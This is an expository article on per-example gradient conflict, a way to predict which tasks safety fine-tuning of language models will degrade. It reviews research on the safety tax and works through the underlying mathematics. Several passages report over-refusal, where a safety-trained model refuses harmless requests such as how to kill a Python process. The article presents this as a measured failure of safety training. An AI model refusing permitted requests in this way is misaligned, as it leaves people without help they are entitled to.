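# Per-Example Gradient Conflict as a Way to Find Where Safety Training Costs Capability

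## What safety training can cost a model, and why look at gradients

Per-example gradient conflict is a measurement on a neural network that has to serve two purposes. For a language model, these are usually safety (refusing to help with a harmful request) and ordinary work (solving a maths problem, recalling a fact). For a single example, it compares the change in the model's parameters that would help one purpose with the change that would help the other. If the two changes oppose each other, the example is in conflict. Developers are interested in this because safety training sometimes makes a model worse at other things, and they would like to know which things before their users find out.

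### Training, loss and gradients

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures error. For text the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target, so a target with probability 0.5 costs 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.6. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter: it records how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. A training step goes the opposite way,

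$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step.

Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller, chosen dataset. Safety training is a form of fine-tuning. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, uses harmful requests paired with written refusals and lowers the loss on the refusals. Preference training uses two answers to the same request, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common version. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. All three methods update the model with gradient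 steps like the one above, so the same arithmetic applies to each.

The capability that a model loses during safety training is called its alignment tax, or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include the trouble of implementing a safety technique. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to earlier work on image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers trained them to withstand adversarial noise.

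### The tax in reasoning models

Some of the largest measured losses come from large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked reasoning. They made two fine-tuned versions, each by training all the parameters for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One version used DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of thinking and a flat refusal. The other used a sample from SafeChain, a dataset with long chains of thought. The table gives, in percent, accuracy on three hard maths and science tests and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

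| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain sample | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy below its level before any reasoning training. The SafeChain sample lowered accuracy by seven points and eliminated half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two more reasoning models with the same ancestor, using only GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's accuracy by about 15 points. With SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost one point, or two questions out of 198. LIMO-32B lost eight points and became no safer (harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%). Losing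 accuracy without gaining safety fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable.

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had reported quite different results from fine-tuning two smaller reasoning models, R1-7B and R1-8B, on the full dataset of 40,000 examples. R1-7B's score rose from 83.4% to 83.6% on MATH-500 and from 39.3% to 39.6% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, while its share of safe answers on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, rose from 36.4% to 53.4%.

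Differences in the training data may explain why the two results differ. More than 22,000 of the 40,000 SafeChain examples are harmless requests, while Huang and colleagues sampled only harmful ones. A larger model of the R1 family also wrote the SafeChain answers, so R1-7B and R1-8B were learning from text much like their own. Huang and colleagues make a similar guess about why their DeepSeek model lost so little. Jiang and colleagues also found a large capability loss in their control condition, which used the same requests but answers from GPT-3.5. There, R1-7B reached 95.2% on StrongReject but fell from 39.3% to 14.5% on LiveCodeBench. Both papers are consistent with the idea that the loss depends heavily on how closely the safety data resemble the model's own text.

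Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this directly. They had the model under training, s1.1-7B, rephrase the thinking and refusals in the safety data in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten version. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% before training to 18.5% with the original DirectRefusal dataset, but only to 48.7% with the rewritten one. The share of safe answers was slightly lower with the rewritten data, at 96.3% compared with 99.5%. Rewriting also raised accuracy after training from 21.1% to 42.3% for a second dataset, R1-ACT, but only from 40.7% to 44.1% for a third, STAR-1. The experiment does not rule out a less interesting explanation, that training on the rewritten data may simply have moved the parameters less. A model already assigns high probability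 to text it has written, so the loss and its gradient are probably smaller.

Other work finds a much smaller tax. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning. With an ordinary method and a single safety reward, a 14-billion-parameter model's average over five general tests fell from 73.4% to 72.5%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.5% to 61.8%. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that its own method lowered scores by no more than 1% on most benchmarks and by 2.67% at worst, though most of the methods it compared against significantly damaged maths and coding. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which has the model generate its own safety data, also finds a favourable balance between safety and reasoning. Even s1.1-7B showed almost no tax when Xie and colleagues trained a small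 set of added parameters on the rewritten data instead of training the whole model. It reached 98.7% safe answers and 59.2% accuracy, slightly above its starting accuracy. The matching run on the original data is not a useful comparison, because its three safety scores were identical to the untrained model's and it had apparently learned nothing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, sensibly recommends that developers measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume a loss.

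### Three costs under one average

At least three different things can go wrong in a model after safety training, and a single benchmark average mixes them.

One side effect of safety training is over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request, often because the wording resembles a harmful one, as with a question about how to kill a Python process. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, attribute this to optimizing one fixed objective for two conflicting preferences. Over-refusal hardly affects scores on maths and science tests, because nothing in them looks dangerous.

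Safety training can also make a model lose knowledge or reasoning ability, so that it can no longer find answers it used to find. This is what people usually mean by a "tax."

The last is a changed answer format. The model might still be able to solve the problem, but it reasons more briefly or lays out its answer in a way that the test's grader parses incorrectly. Jiang and colleagues' control run may be an example. The same training that cut R1-7B's LiveCodeBench score by 25 points raised its score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 39.0% to 62.2%. Safety answers from GPT-3.5 are unlikely to have taught the model to program. More likely, they changed how it writes, which helped on one test and hurt on the other. The recovery that Xie and colleagues got from rewriting also suggests that format matters, since only the wording changed, not the requests or the decisions to refuse.

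These side effects can occur separately. In the SAVeR² experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model's general average fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.7% to 47.7% when the training mix contained no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Checking only the general average would have missed that rise. Among Xie and colleagues' datasets, R1-ACT hurt reasoning far more than STAR-1 did, yet the model trained on R1-ACT answered 81.2% of the harmless requests in an over-refusal test, compared with 49.2% for the model trained on STAR-1.

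An average can also hide a loss by combining it with gains. Sun, Zhang and colleagues put Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through supervised safety training followed by DPO. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely moved (73.5% to 72.1%). Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, fell from 64.3% to 51.9%, and its score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 3.3% to 0.5%. They report an average gain of 34% for this run, which is the mean of the percentage changes on ten tests, four of them about safety. One safety test, on which the score rose from 16.0% to 65.8%, accounts for about 31 of the 34 points. Sun and colleagues tell readers to rely on the separate scores. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), a study of DPO, warns more strongly that a model can pass the aggregate while failing most of the individual probes in it.

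Separate scores for each benchmark help, but they don't show which problems a model lost. When s1.1-32B fell from 91.6% to 48.8% on MATH500, it lost a net 214 of the 500 problems. These could have been the long problems, the geometry problems, or the ones worded most like something in the refusal data. A developer can find out after training by running the finished model on every problem. Identifying the problems before or during training is harder, but per-example gradients might make it possible.

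### What a gradient might locate

The case for trying rests on one line of calculus. Suppose that a training step follows the safety gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$, and let $g_{\text{task}}$ be the gradient of the loss on some ordinary task. For a small step,

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{safe}}) \approx L_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_{\text{task}}, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

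The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. If the sum is negative, the gradients conflict, meaning that the step that makes the model safer raises the task loss. The task can be a whole benchmark or a single maths problem with its worked solution. For a single problem, we can use the inner product to predict whether the safety step will raise the loss on that problem, which requires computing a gradient but no training run.

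The inner product is the same whichever gradient comes first, so when the two gradients clash, a step that helps the task would also weaken safety. The first two rows of the table above are an example on a large scale, with harmful answers rising from 16.7% to 60.4% as the model learned to reason. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared two finished versions of the open model OLMo 3. In one test, the reasoning version gave harmful answers to 7.6% of the requests and the ordinary version to 3.9%, although the two also differ in their training data.

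Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse in theory where conflict should appear when a model is trained on safety and task data together. Their upper limit on the lost capability is a sum over the inputs that occur in both datasets, and each input counts for more the further apart its two desired answers are. This fits over-refusal, where similar requests call for opposite responses, better than it fits lost maths ability. Harmful questions and competition problems have no inputs in common, so the theorem implies that joint training should not reduce maths ability. But the theorem assumes a model flexible enough to learn each set of answers exactly, which rules out interference between unrelated skills that share parameters. Huang and colleagues also trained on safety data alone, which the theorem does not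 cover. Interference through shared parameters does show up in gradients, because they are taken on those parameters.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues say that interference between gradients is only one source of the tax. They also list the choice of data, a badly specified objective, the calibration of refusals, the optimizer's settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks. A changed answer format is a further difficulty, because if a grader rejects a correct answer for its layout, the loss on a reference solution may have little to do with the score.

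Per-example scores can be used to look for either damaged behaviours or damaging training examples. Scoring task examples against a fixed safety gradient gives a list of problems or requests that the model will probably handle worse. Scoring safety examples against a fixed task gradient might give a short list of examples to drop or rewrite, but such a list may not exist. If Xie and colleagues are right about style, the harm from DirectRefusal comes from a way of writing that all its examples share, and removing the worst fifty would change little. In SAVeR², Sun and colleagues score each reasoning example against the safety gradient, but they use the scores to choose which reasoning examples to train on, not to predict which skills will suffer.

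The remaining target is a location inside the model. Because the inner product is a sum over parameters, one can split it by layer or smaller component to see where the negative terms are concentrated, as a later study does for attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. A developer could then freeze those parameters during safety training. But knowing where the objectives conflict does not reveal which requests will go wrong, and a single component can account for a large share of the conflict in thousands of unrelated examples.

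## What the conflict score says about one example

All of these uses depend on predicting how much a safety step will raise or lower the loss on a single task example. The prediction comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value, slope and curvature there.

### From a safety step to a task loss

Let $L_i$ be the loss on task example $i$, say a maths problem with its worked solution, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of that loss. If the parameters move by a small vector $\delta$, then

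$$L_i(\theta+\delta) = L_i(\theta) + \langle g_i, \delta\rangle + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_i\,\delta + \dots$$

The matrix $H_i$ holds the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the slopes themselves change as the parameters move. A safety step moves the parameters by $\delta = -\eta\, g_{\text{safe}}$, so the change in the task loss is

$$\Delta L_i = -\eta\,\langle g_i, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle + \tfrac12\,\eta^2\, g_{\text{safe}}^\top H_i\, g_{\text{safe}} + \dots$$

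Halving $\eta$ halves the first term but divides the second by four. For a small enough step, the first term therefore decides whether the loss goes up or down (unless the inner product is exactly zero), and dropping the rest leaves the approximation given earlier:

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\eta\,\langle g_i, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

Unless marked "cosine", the conflict score in this section is this inner product, so a negative score predicts harm to the task example.

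Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, give an example with one parameter and two losses, $(\theta-10)^2$ and $\theta^2$. At $\theta=5$ the slopes are −10 and 10, so the losses conflict. With $\eta=0.1$, a step on the second loss moves $\theta$ from 5 to 4 and raises the first loss from 25 to 36. The formula predicts a rise of 10, and the actual rise is 11. With $\eta=0.01$, the predicted rise is 1.00 and the actual rise is 1.01. At $\theta=-20$, both slopes are negative, and a step on either loss lowers the other. The same two losses can agree at one point in training and conflict at another, so a score applies only to the parameters at which it was computed.

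Other researchers had already used this quantity for other purposes. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, studied models that learn from a changing stream of data. They call a positive inner product between the gradients of two examples "transfer" and a negative one "interference". Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, asked how a small gradient step on one image changes the loss on another, and derived the same formula. They call two examples "stiff" if a step on one also lowers the loss on the other.

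### Size and direction

The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is a common alternative to the inner product:

$$\cos(g_i, g_{\text{safe}}) = \frac{\langle g_i, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert}.$$

The cosine runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). It ignores how long the gradients are, so it gives only the direction. The inner product gives the predicted size of the damage.

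If a model has two parameters, a safety gradient of (2, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1, the safety step lowers the first parameter by 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged. The results for three task examples are as follows.

| Task example | Gradient | Inner product | Predicted change in loss | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (−1, 2) | −2.0 | +0.20 | −0.45 |
| b | (1, 0.5) | 2.0 | −0.20 | 0.89 |
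| c | (−0.1, 3) | −0.2 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The safety step raises the loss on example a and lowers it on example b. Example c has the longest gradient of the three, but nearly all of it lies along the parameter that the safety step doesn't change, so its loss barely changes.

The inner product and the cosine rank these three examples in the same order, but they can disagree when task gradients differ in length. Suppose a fourth example, d, has the gradient (−0.05, 0). Its cosine is −1, the worst possible, but its predicted loss increase is only 0.01, half of c's and a twentieth of a's. A gradient this short can occur when the model already gives the right answer a high probability, because little error remains. As long as every example is compared with the same safety gradient, that gradient's length doesn't contribute to the disagreement, because it multiplies every inner product by the same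 number.

The inner product is the more natural choice for a developer who wants to know which problems will get worse. The cosine is useful when gradient lengths vary for reasons unrelated to behaviour, such as the length of the answer. Fort and colleagues reported both the average cosine and the average sign of the inner product, because the sign showed differences between classes of images more clearly and the cosine was more useful within a class.

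The predicted changes for a, b and c average only +0.007, so a developer watching the average loss would see almost no change, although a's loss rises by 0.20. Similar cancellation occurs in the measured performance of real models. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, recorded the success rate on each prompt at several checkpoints. For each prompt, they took the best rate reached so far, then split the net improvement into the rise from the start to that best rate and the later fall from it. In one run, Qwen2.5-3B learned from successful maths solutions in the order a reinforcement learning run had produced them. The average rise was 15.6 points and the average fall was 7.9, leaving a net gain of 7.7. The average success rate alone would have shown steady-looking progress and no forgetting.

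Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* for scoring knowledge tests the same way, because remembering one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. They count the questions a model stops answering correctly separately from those it starts answering correctly. Neither paper is about safety training, but a per-example conflict score would have to predict what they measure.

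### Averages of scores

Inner products average correctly. The gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients, so for $n$ task examples

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle g_i, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle = \Big\langle \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i,\; g_{\text{safe}}\Big\rangle.$$

The mean of the per-example scores on a benchmark therefore equals the score computed from the benchmark's mean gradient. For examples a, b and c, the mean gradient is about (−0.033, 1.833). Its inner product with the safety gradient is −0.067, which gives the same +0.007 as before.

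Cosines have no such property, because each one has its own divisor. The mean of the three cosines is +0.14, which looks like agreement between safety and the task. The cosine of the mean gradient is −0.02, which is a slight conflict and has the correct sign. The two differ because example b has a large cosine but the shortest gradient, so it affects the mean cosine more than the mean gradient. Averaging per-example cosines to summarize a benchmark can therefore give the wrong sign for the predicted effect.

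### The full matrix

The safety gradient is an average over a batch of safety examples. Without averaging, the inner products between safety and task gradients form a matrix with one row for each safety example and one column for each task example. Suppose the safety gradient (2, 0) is the mean of the gradients of two examples, $s_1 = (3, 1)$ and $s_2 = (1, -1)$.

| Safety example | a | b | c | Row mean |
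|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | −1.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.73 |
| $s_2$ | −3.0 | 0.5 | −3.1 | −1.87 |
| Column mean | −2.0 | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.07 |

Each column mean is the score of one task example against the whole safety batch, which matches the inner product found earlier, and points to behaviours that the safety batch damages. Each row mean is the score of one safety example against the average task loss, and points to the training examples that cause damage. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same arithmetic to trace a change in one test loss back to the training examples in a batch. The paper calls examples that lower the test loss "proponents" and examples that raise it "opponents".

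The row and column means hide differences between individual cells. Judged by row mean, $s_2$ is the safety example to drop. Training on $s_1$ alone would lower the average task loss, but the predicted change for a would still be +0.10. Example c has a small column mean because two large effects in opposite directions nearly cancel. If the next batch contained more examples like $s_2$, c would be among the most harmed.

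The row means are more useful when the safety examples differ more from one another. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared per-example gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat during safety training. The gradients of harmful requests paired with refusals were very similar, and most of their combined squared length lay along a few directions. The gradients of ordinary requests, and of harmless requests that look harmful, were more scattered. When safety gradients are nearly parallel, the rows of the matrix are nearly multiples of one another, and no short list of bad safety examples stands out. The columns can still differ a great deal, so for a dataset like this one, scoring the task examples looks more promising than scoring the safety examples.

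Averages over blocks of cells can also show which kinds of example help each other. Fort and colleagues trained an image classifier on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then averaged the scores for every pair of classes. The dataset sorts its classes into groups of five related ones. Although the classifier never saw those groups, scores were higher within a group than between unrelated classes, and there was a fainter division between living and non-living things. This supports the idea that gradients reflect something about content, at least in a small image model. The pattern faded once the network began to overfit (memorize its training images), when scores fell towards zero even within a class. A matrix from an overfitted model may therefore show little about which examples belong together.

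Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, summarize such a matrix by its most negative entry. A training set has gradient confusion of at most $\kappa$ if no inner product between two of its examples is below $-\kappa$. They prove that training converges quickly when confusion is low. For the table above, the equivalent bound would be 3.1, set by $s_2$ and c. This bound is useful for studying training speed, where it matters how strongly any two examples can conflict. It is less useful for finding where safety training harms capability, because the batch as a whole hardly harms c.

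### What makes a pair of examples conflict

An inner product over billions of parameters does not explain why two examples conflict. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one training example on another into three factors. Their result concerns logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before turning them into probabilities. After one step on a training input $x_s$, the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens for another input $x_i$ change by

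$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_i) \approx -\eta\, A_i\, K_{is}\, r_s.$$

From right to left:

- $r_s$ is the error on the training example: the model's predicted probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest.
- $K_{is}$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel. It multiplies the slopes of the logits for $x_i$ by the slopes of the logits for $x_s$, and so measures how far a change made for one input carries over to the other.
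- $A_i$ turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability, taking into account that the probabilities must add up to one.

The proof is the Taylor expansion again, with the chain rule applied to both gradients. To get back to the conflict score, take the change for the correct token of the task example and reverse its sign, because the loss is minus the log-probability. For answers of one token this gives

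$$\langle g_i, g_s\rangle = r_i^\top K_{is}\, r_s,$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient of the safety example and $r_i$ is the model's error on the task example. For longer answers, one adds up the same expression over pairs of tokens.

In a toy case, the vocabulary contains only "Sorry" and "Sure", and $K_{is}$ is the identity matrix, so any change to the logits of one input carries over fully to the other. The safety example is a harmful request with the target "Sorry", to which the model gives probability 0.2, so its error is (−0.8, 0.8). The task example is a harmless request with the target "Sure". If the model already gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9, the error is (0.1, −0.1) and the score is −0.16. With $\eta=0.1$, the loss rises by about 0.016 and the probability of "Sure" falls to just under 0.89. If the probability of "Sure" starts at 0.5 instead, the error is (0.5, −0.5) and the score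 is −0.8. The probability then falls to 0.46, and a model that always picks the most likely token will refuse the harmless request.

A damaging conflict therefore needs two inputs that the model handles similarly, targets that pull the shared logits in opposite directions, and a task answer that the model has not yet mastered. A large kernel alone does not establish a conflict. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the decomposition to safety training and found that the overall size of the kernel between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them stayed high throughout training. Because the size of a matrix is never negative, it shows how strongly training on one prompt could affect the other, but not in which direction. A step on a second harmful request with the target "Sorry" would have the same large kernel but a positive score.

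Ren and Sutherland also looked for this kind of spillover in real language models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples from general preference datasets and, every 25 updates, measured the probability of various answers to 500 of the prompts. One of the answers they measured for each prompt was the correct answer to a different training question, and its probability kept rising. Refusals could spread from harmful requests to unrelated ones in the same way, though the experiment did not involve refusals specifically.

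For DPO, the safety gradient has two parts, one for the preferred answer and one for the rejected answer. Each has its own kernel with the task example, so the two parts can partly cancel. Both parts shrink as the model learns to separate the answers. Ren and Sutherland found that when the second part lowers the probability of an answer that was already unlikely, probability moves to whatever was already most likely and away from nearly everything else. They call this effect squeezing. During DPO, almost all the answers they tracked became less probable, including the preferred ones. A task example might therefore lose probability even if it doesn't resemble the preferred answer.

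The decomposition does not directly cover the usual forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it assumes that training uses fixed answers. The Taylor prediction is more general. It requires only the task gradient and the actual change in the parameters, whatever training method produced that change.

### What the score assumes

The formula can be very accurate for the single small step it describes. Garima and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss for 100 test images at each update of a small network with 240,000 parameters, and found a correlation of 0.978. They used low learning rates and large batches, which make the approximation more accurate. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* relies on the same property to credit training data for the performance of much larger models, where each iteration changes performance so little that a first- or second-order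 expansion suffices.

Safety training takes many steps, though, and a score computed at the start may not stay accurate to the end. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025) show that training behaves like learning with a fixed kernel when a penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to its starting parameters, which gives some reason to expect the score to hold. But Ren and Sutherland saw effects change sign during ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Rephrased versions of a target answer first became more probable and later less so. Shen and colleagues' results also suggest that effects change during training. When they shuffled the maths solutions from the run described above, the average fall from each prompt's best success rate dropped from 7.9 points to 3.6, whereas the order of the examples would make no difference if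 every effect were fixed at the start.

The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but most language model training uses Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales the step for each parameter. On its first update, Adam moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by roughly the same amount, so a step on $s_1$ follows (1, 1) instead of (3, 1). The inner product with $a$ changes from −1 to +1, and the predicted harm becomes a predicted benefit. Garima and colleagues note that the formula needs adjusting for such optimizers.

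Finally, the loss has to track the behaviour the developer cares about. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use the loss on small reference datasets as a stand-in for benchmark scores, because the scores often take a lot of compute or have no gradient. But the loss can rise without a change in behaviour. In the toy case above, it rose for both versions of the harmless request, and only the undecided model began to refuse. A rise in the loss on one worked solution may also mean only that the model is now more likely to produce a different correct solution.

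Checking the score against right and wrong answers is difficult because some answers change by luck. Harmon and colleagues note that if a model guesses at random on two-option questions before and after training, a quarter of the questions will go from right to wrong with no change in knowledge. They correct for this by subtracting the expected number of lucky changes from the total, but this can't identify which questions changed by luck. A better test of a per-example score is to sample several answers to each question and compare success rates, as Shen and colleagues did.

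## Computing the gradients, and errors from dimension, noise and answer length

The worked examples so far had two parameters. In a real model, each gradient has one entry for every parameter, so researchers compress the gradients before comparing them. Compression introduces errors, and so do the choice of examples and the length of their answers.

### The procedure

A developer first chooses a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters from some point in training. To predict what safety training will damage, the obvious choice is the model just before that training begins, but gradients change fastest at the start of training. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 instructions and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. The gradient directions of held-out examples could change substantially over the early steps, but they soon settled.

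Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the practical effect in *LESS*, a method that selects fine-tuning data by gradient similarity. They scored about 270,000 candidate examples, trained Llama-2-7B on the top 5%, and averaged its results on three benchmarks. Scores computed on the original model gave an average of 46.2, almost no better than the 46.0 from random selection. Scores computed after a short warm-up run on a random 5% of the data gave 49.3. The runs without a warm-up also left out a correction for the Adam optimizer, but in a separate test, dropping that correction lowered performance by only 0.8 points. A similar approach for safety would be to train briefly on the safety data and then score the task examples, though by then the model may already have lost some capability.

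Researchers' choice of checkpoint can also make their results look better than they are. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, scored ordinary fine-tuning examples by how far each one pushes a model towards harmful behaviour. They preferred checkpoints where safety was most sensitive to movement in a harmful direction. In a few cases they switched to a lower-ranked checkpoint because scores from the top one did not consistently predict the damage. A developer who scores examples before training cannot switch on that basis, because the damage is not yet known.

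The next step is to choose the examples and their target answers. A safety example needs a refusal, and a maths problem needs a worked solution, either from a reference set or from the model itself. The target can matter as much as the prompt. Chen and colleagues computed gradients for the same harmless but suspicious-looking prompts twice, once with a helpful answer and once with a refusal. The gradients computed with refusals were more similar to those of truly harmful requests.

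The developer then runs backpropagation on each example. This works backwards through the network from the loss and computes every slope in one pass. Ordinary training backpropagates the average loss of a batch, so it doesn't produce a separate gradient for each example. The simplest way to get separate gradients is to run one example at a time.

Restricting the calculation to part of the model makes each gradient smaller. Chen and colleagues used only layers 12 to 22 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

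$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, with $r$ often 8 or 16, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. In Xia and colleagues' setup, the LoRA gradient had less than 2% as many entries as the model had parameters. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random, so the gradient for $A$ is initially zero. The gradient for $B$ is then the full gradient of $W$ multiplied by the random matrix $A$, which compresses the full gradient and loses some of its detail. If the developer plans to do the safety training with LoRA, these are the right gradients to use, because only $A$ and $B$ will change. If the training will update the whole model, they are an approximation.

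The last steps are to compress each gradient by random projection and take inner products or cosines. Xia and colleagues sum the cosines over four checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate, and *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) reuses their method.

When both vectors are gradients, a negative inner product means conflict. Some researchers instead compare a task gradient with a change in the parameters, such as the weights after safety training minus the weights before. In that case, a positive inner product means conflict, because the change raises the task loss.

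### Memory and time

The sizes below are for a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per number. The LoRA row assumes 2% of the parameters.

| Stored for each example | Numbers | Size | 1,000 examples | 270,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 7 billion | 14 GB | 14 TB | 3,780 TB |
| LoRA gradient | 140 million | 280 MB | 280 GB | 76 TB |
| Projected gradient | 8,192 | 16 KB | 16 MB | 4.4 GB |

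Xia and colleagues report 17.7 GB for their projected gradients, which matches the last entry multiplied by four checkpoints.

Storage is a problem only for a developer who wants the full matrix of safety and task examples or wants to reuse the gradients later. To score task examples against one average safety gradient, a developer can keep that gradient in memory, compute each task gradient in turn, take the inner product of the two, and discard the task gradient. The model and the two gradients occupy about 42 GB and fit, with working memory, on a single 80 GB graphics processor (GPU).

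The inner product is also available without any task gradients. Move the parameters a small distance $\varepsilon$ each way along the safety gradient and measure the task loss at both points:

$$\langle g_i, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle \approx \frac{L_i(\theta+\varepsilon\, g_{\text{safe}}) - L_i(\theta-\varepsilon\, g_{\text{safe}})}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Lu and colleagues used this trick to approximate the kernel between two prompts. They backpropagated one logit of the first prompt, moved the weights in both directions along the resulting gradient with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and recorded the change in the second prompt's logits. They used only the most likely tokens at one position and a subset of the parameters, such as the last few layers. The method needs only two forward passes for each task example, but it gives inner products rather than cosines because it doesn't measure the length of $g_i$.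 It also needs precise arithmetic, because 16-bit numbers hold only about three significant digits and rounding can erase a very small weight change.

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes methods that further reduce the work by computing the inner products during training without forming separate gradients. They can do this because, for one token and one weight matrix, the gradient is the product of two much shorter vectors, the input $a$ to the matrix and the error signal $b$ that backpropagation returns to it. The inner product of two such gradients is $(a_i\cdot a_s)(b_i\cdot b_s)$, which involves only a few thousand numbers. For whole answers, the inner product is the sum of these terms over pairs of tokens.

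Computing the gradients took Xia and colleagues 48 hours on one A100 GPU, or about 0.16 seconds per example at each checkpoint. At that rate, 500 maths problems would take less than two minutes at one checkpoint, although long chains of thought would take longer. Scores from a smaller model can sometimes replace those from a larger one. Scores from Llama-2-7B also selected useful data for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, but scores from the much smaller Pythia models gave Llama-2-7B no clear gain over random selection.

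### What random projection preserves

To compress a gradient $u$ with $d$ entries into $m$ numbers, draw a table $R$ of random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compute

$$p_j(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} R_{ij}\,u_i, \qquad j = 1,\dots,m.$$

Now do the same to another gradient $v$ with the same signs, and multiply the two results:

$$p_j(u)\,p_j(v) = \langle u,v\rangle + \sum_{i\neq l} R_{ij}R_{lj}\,u_i v_l.$$

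The inner product appears because each sign multiplied by itself is 1, while the remaining terms have random signs and average to zero. One such product is a very noisy estimate, but averaging all $m$ of them reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt m$. For two nearly perpendicular gradients, the typical error in the estimated cosine is about $1/\sqrt m$. This error does not depend on the number of parameters $d$, so a few thousand numbers can represent a gradient with billions of entries. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma generalizes this result.

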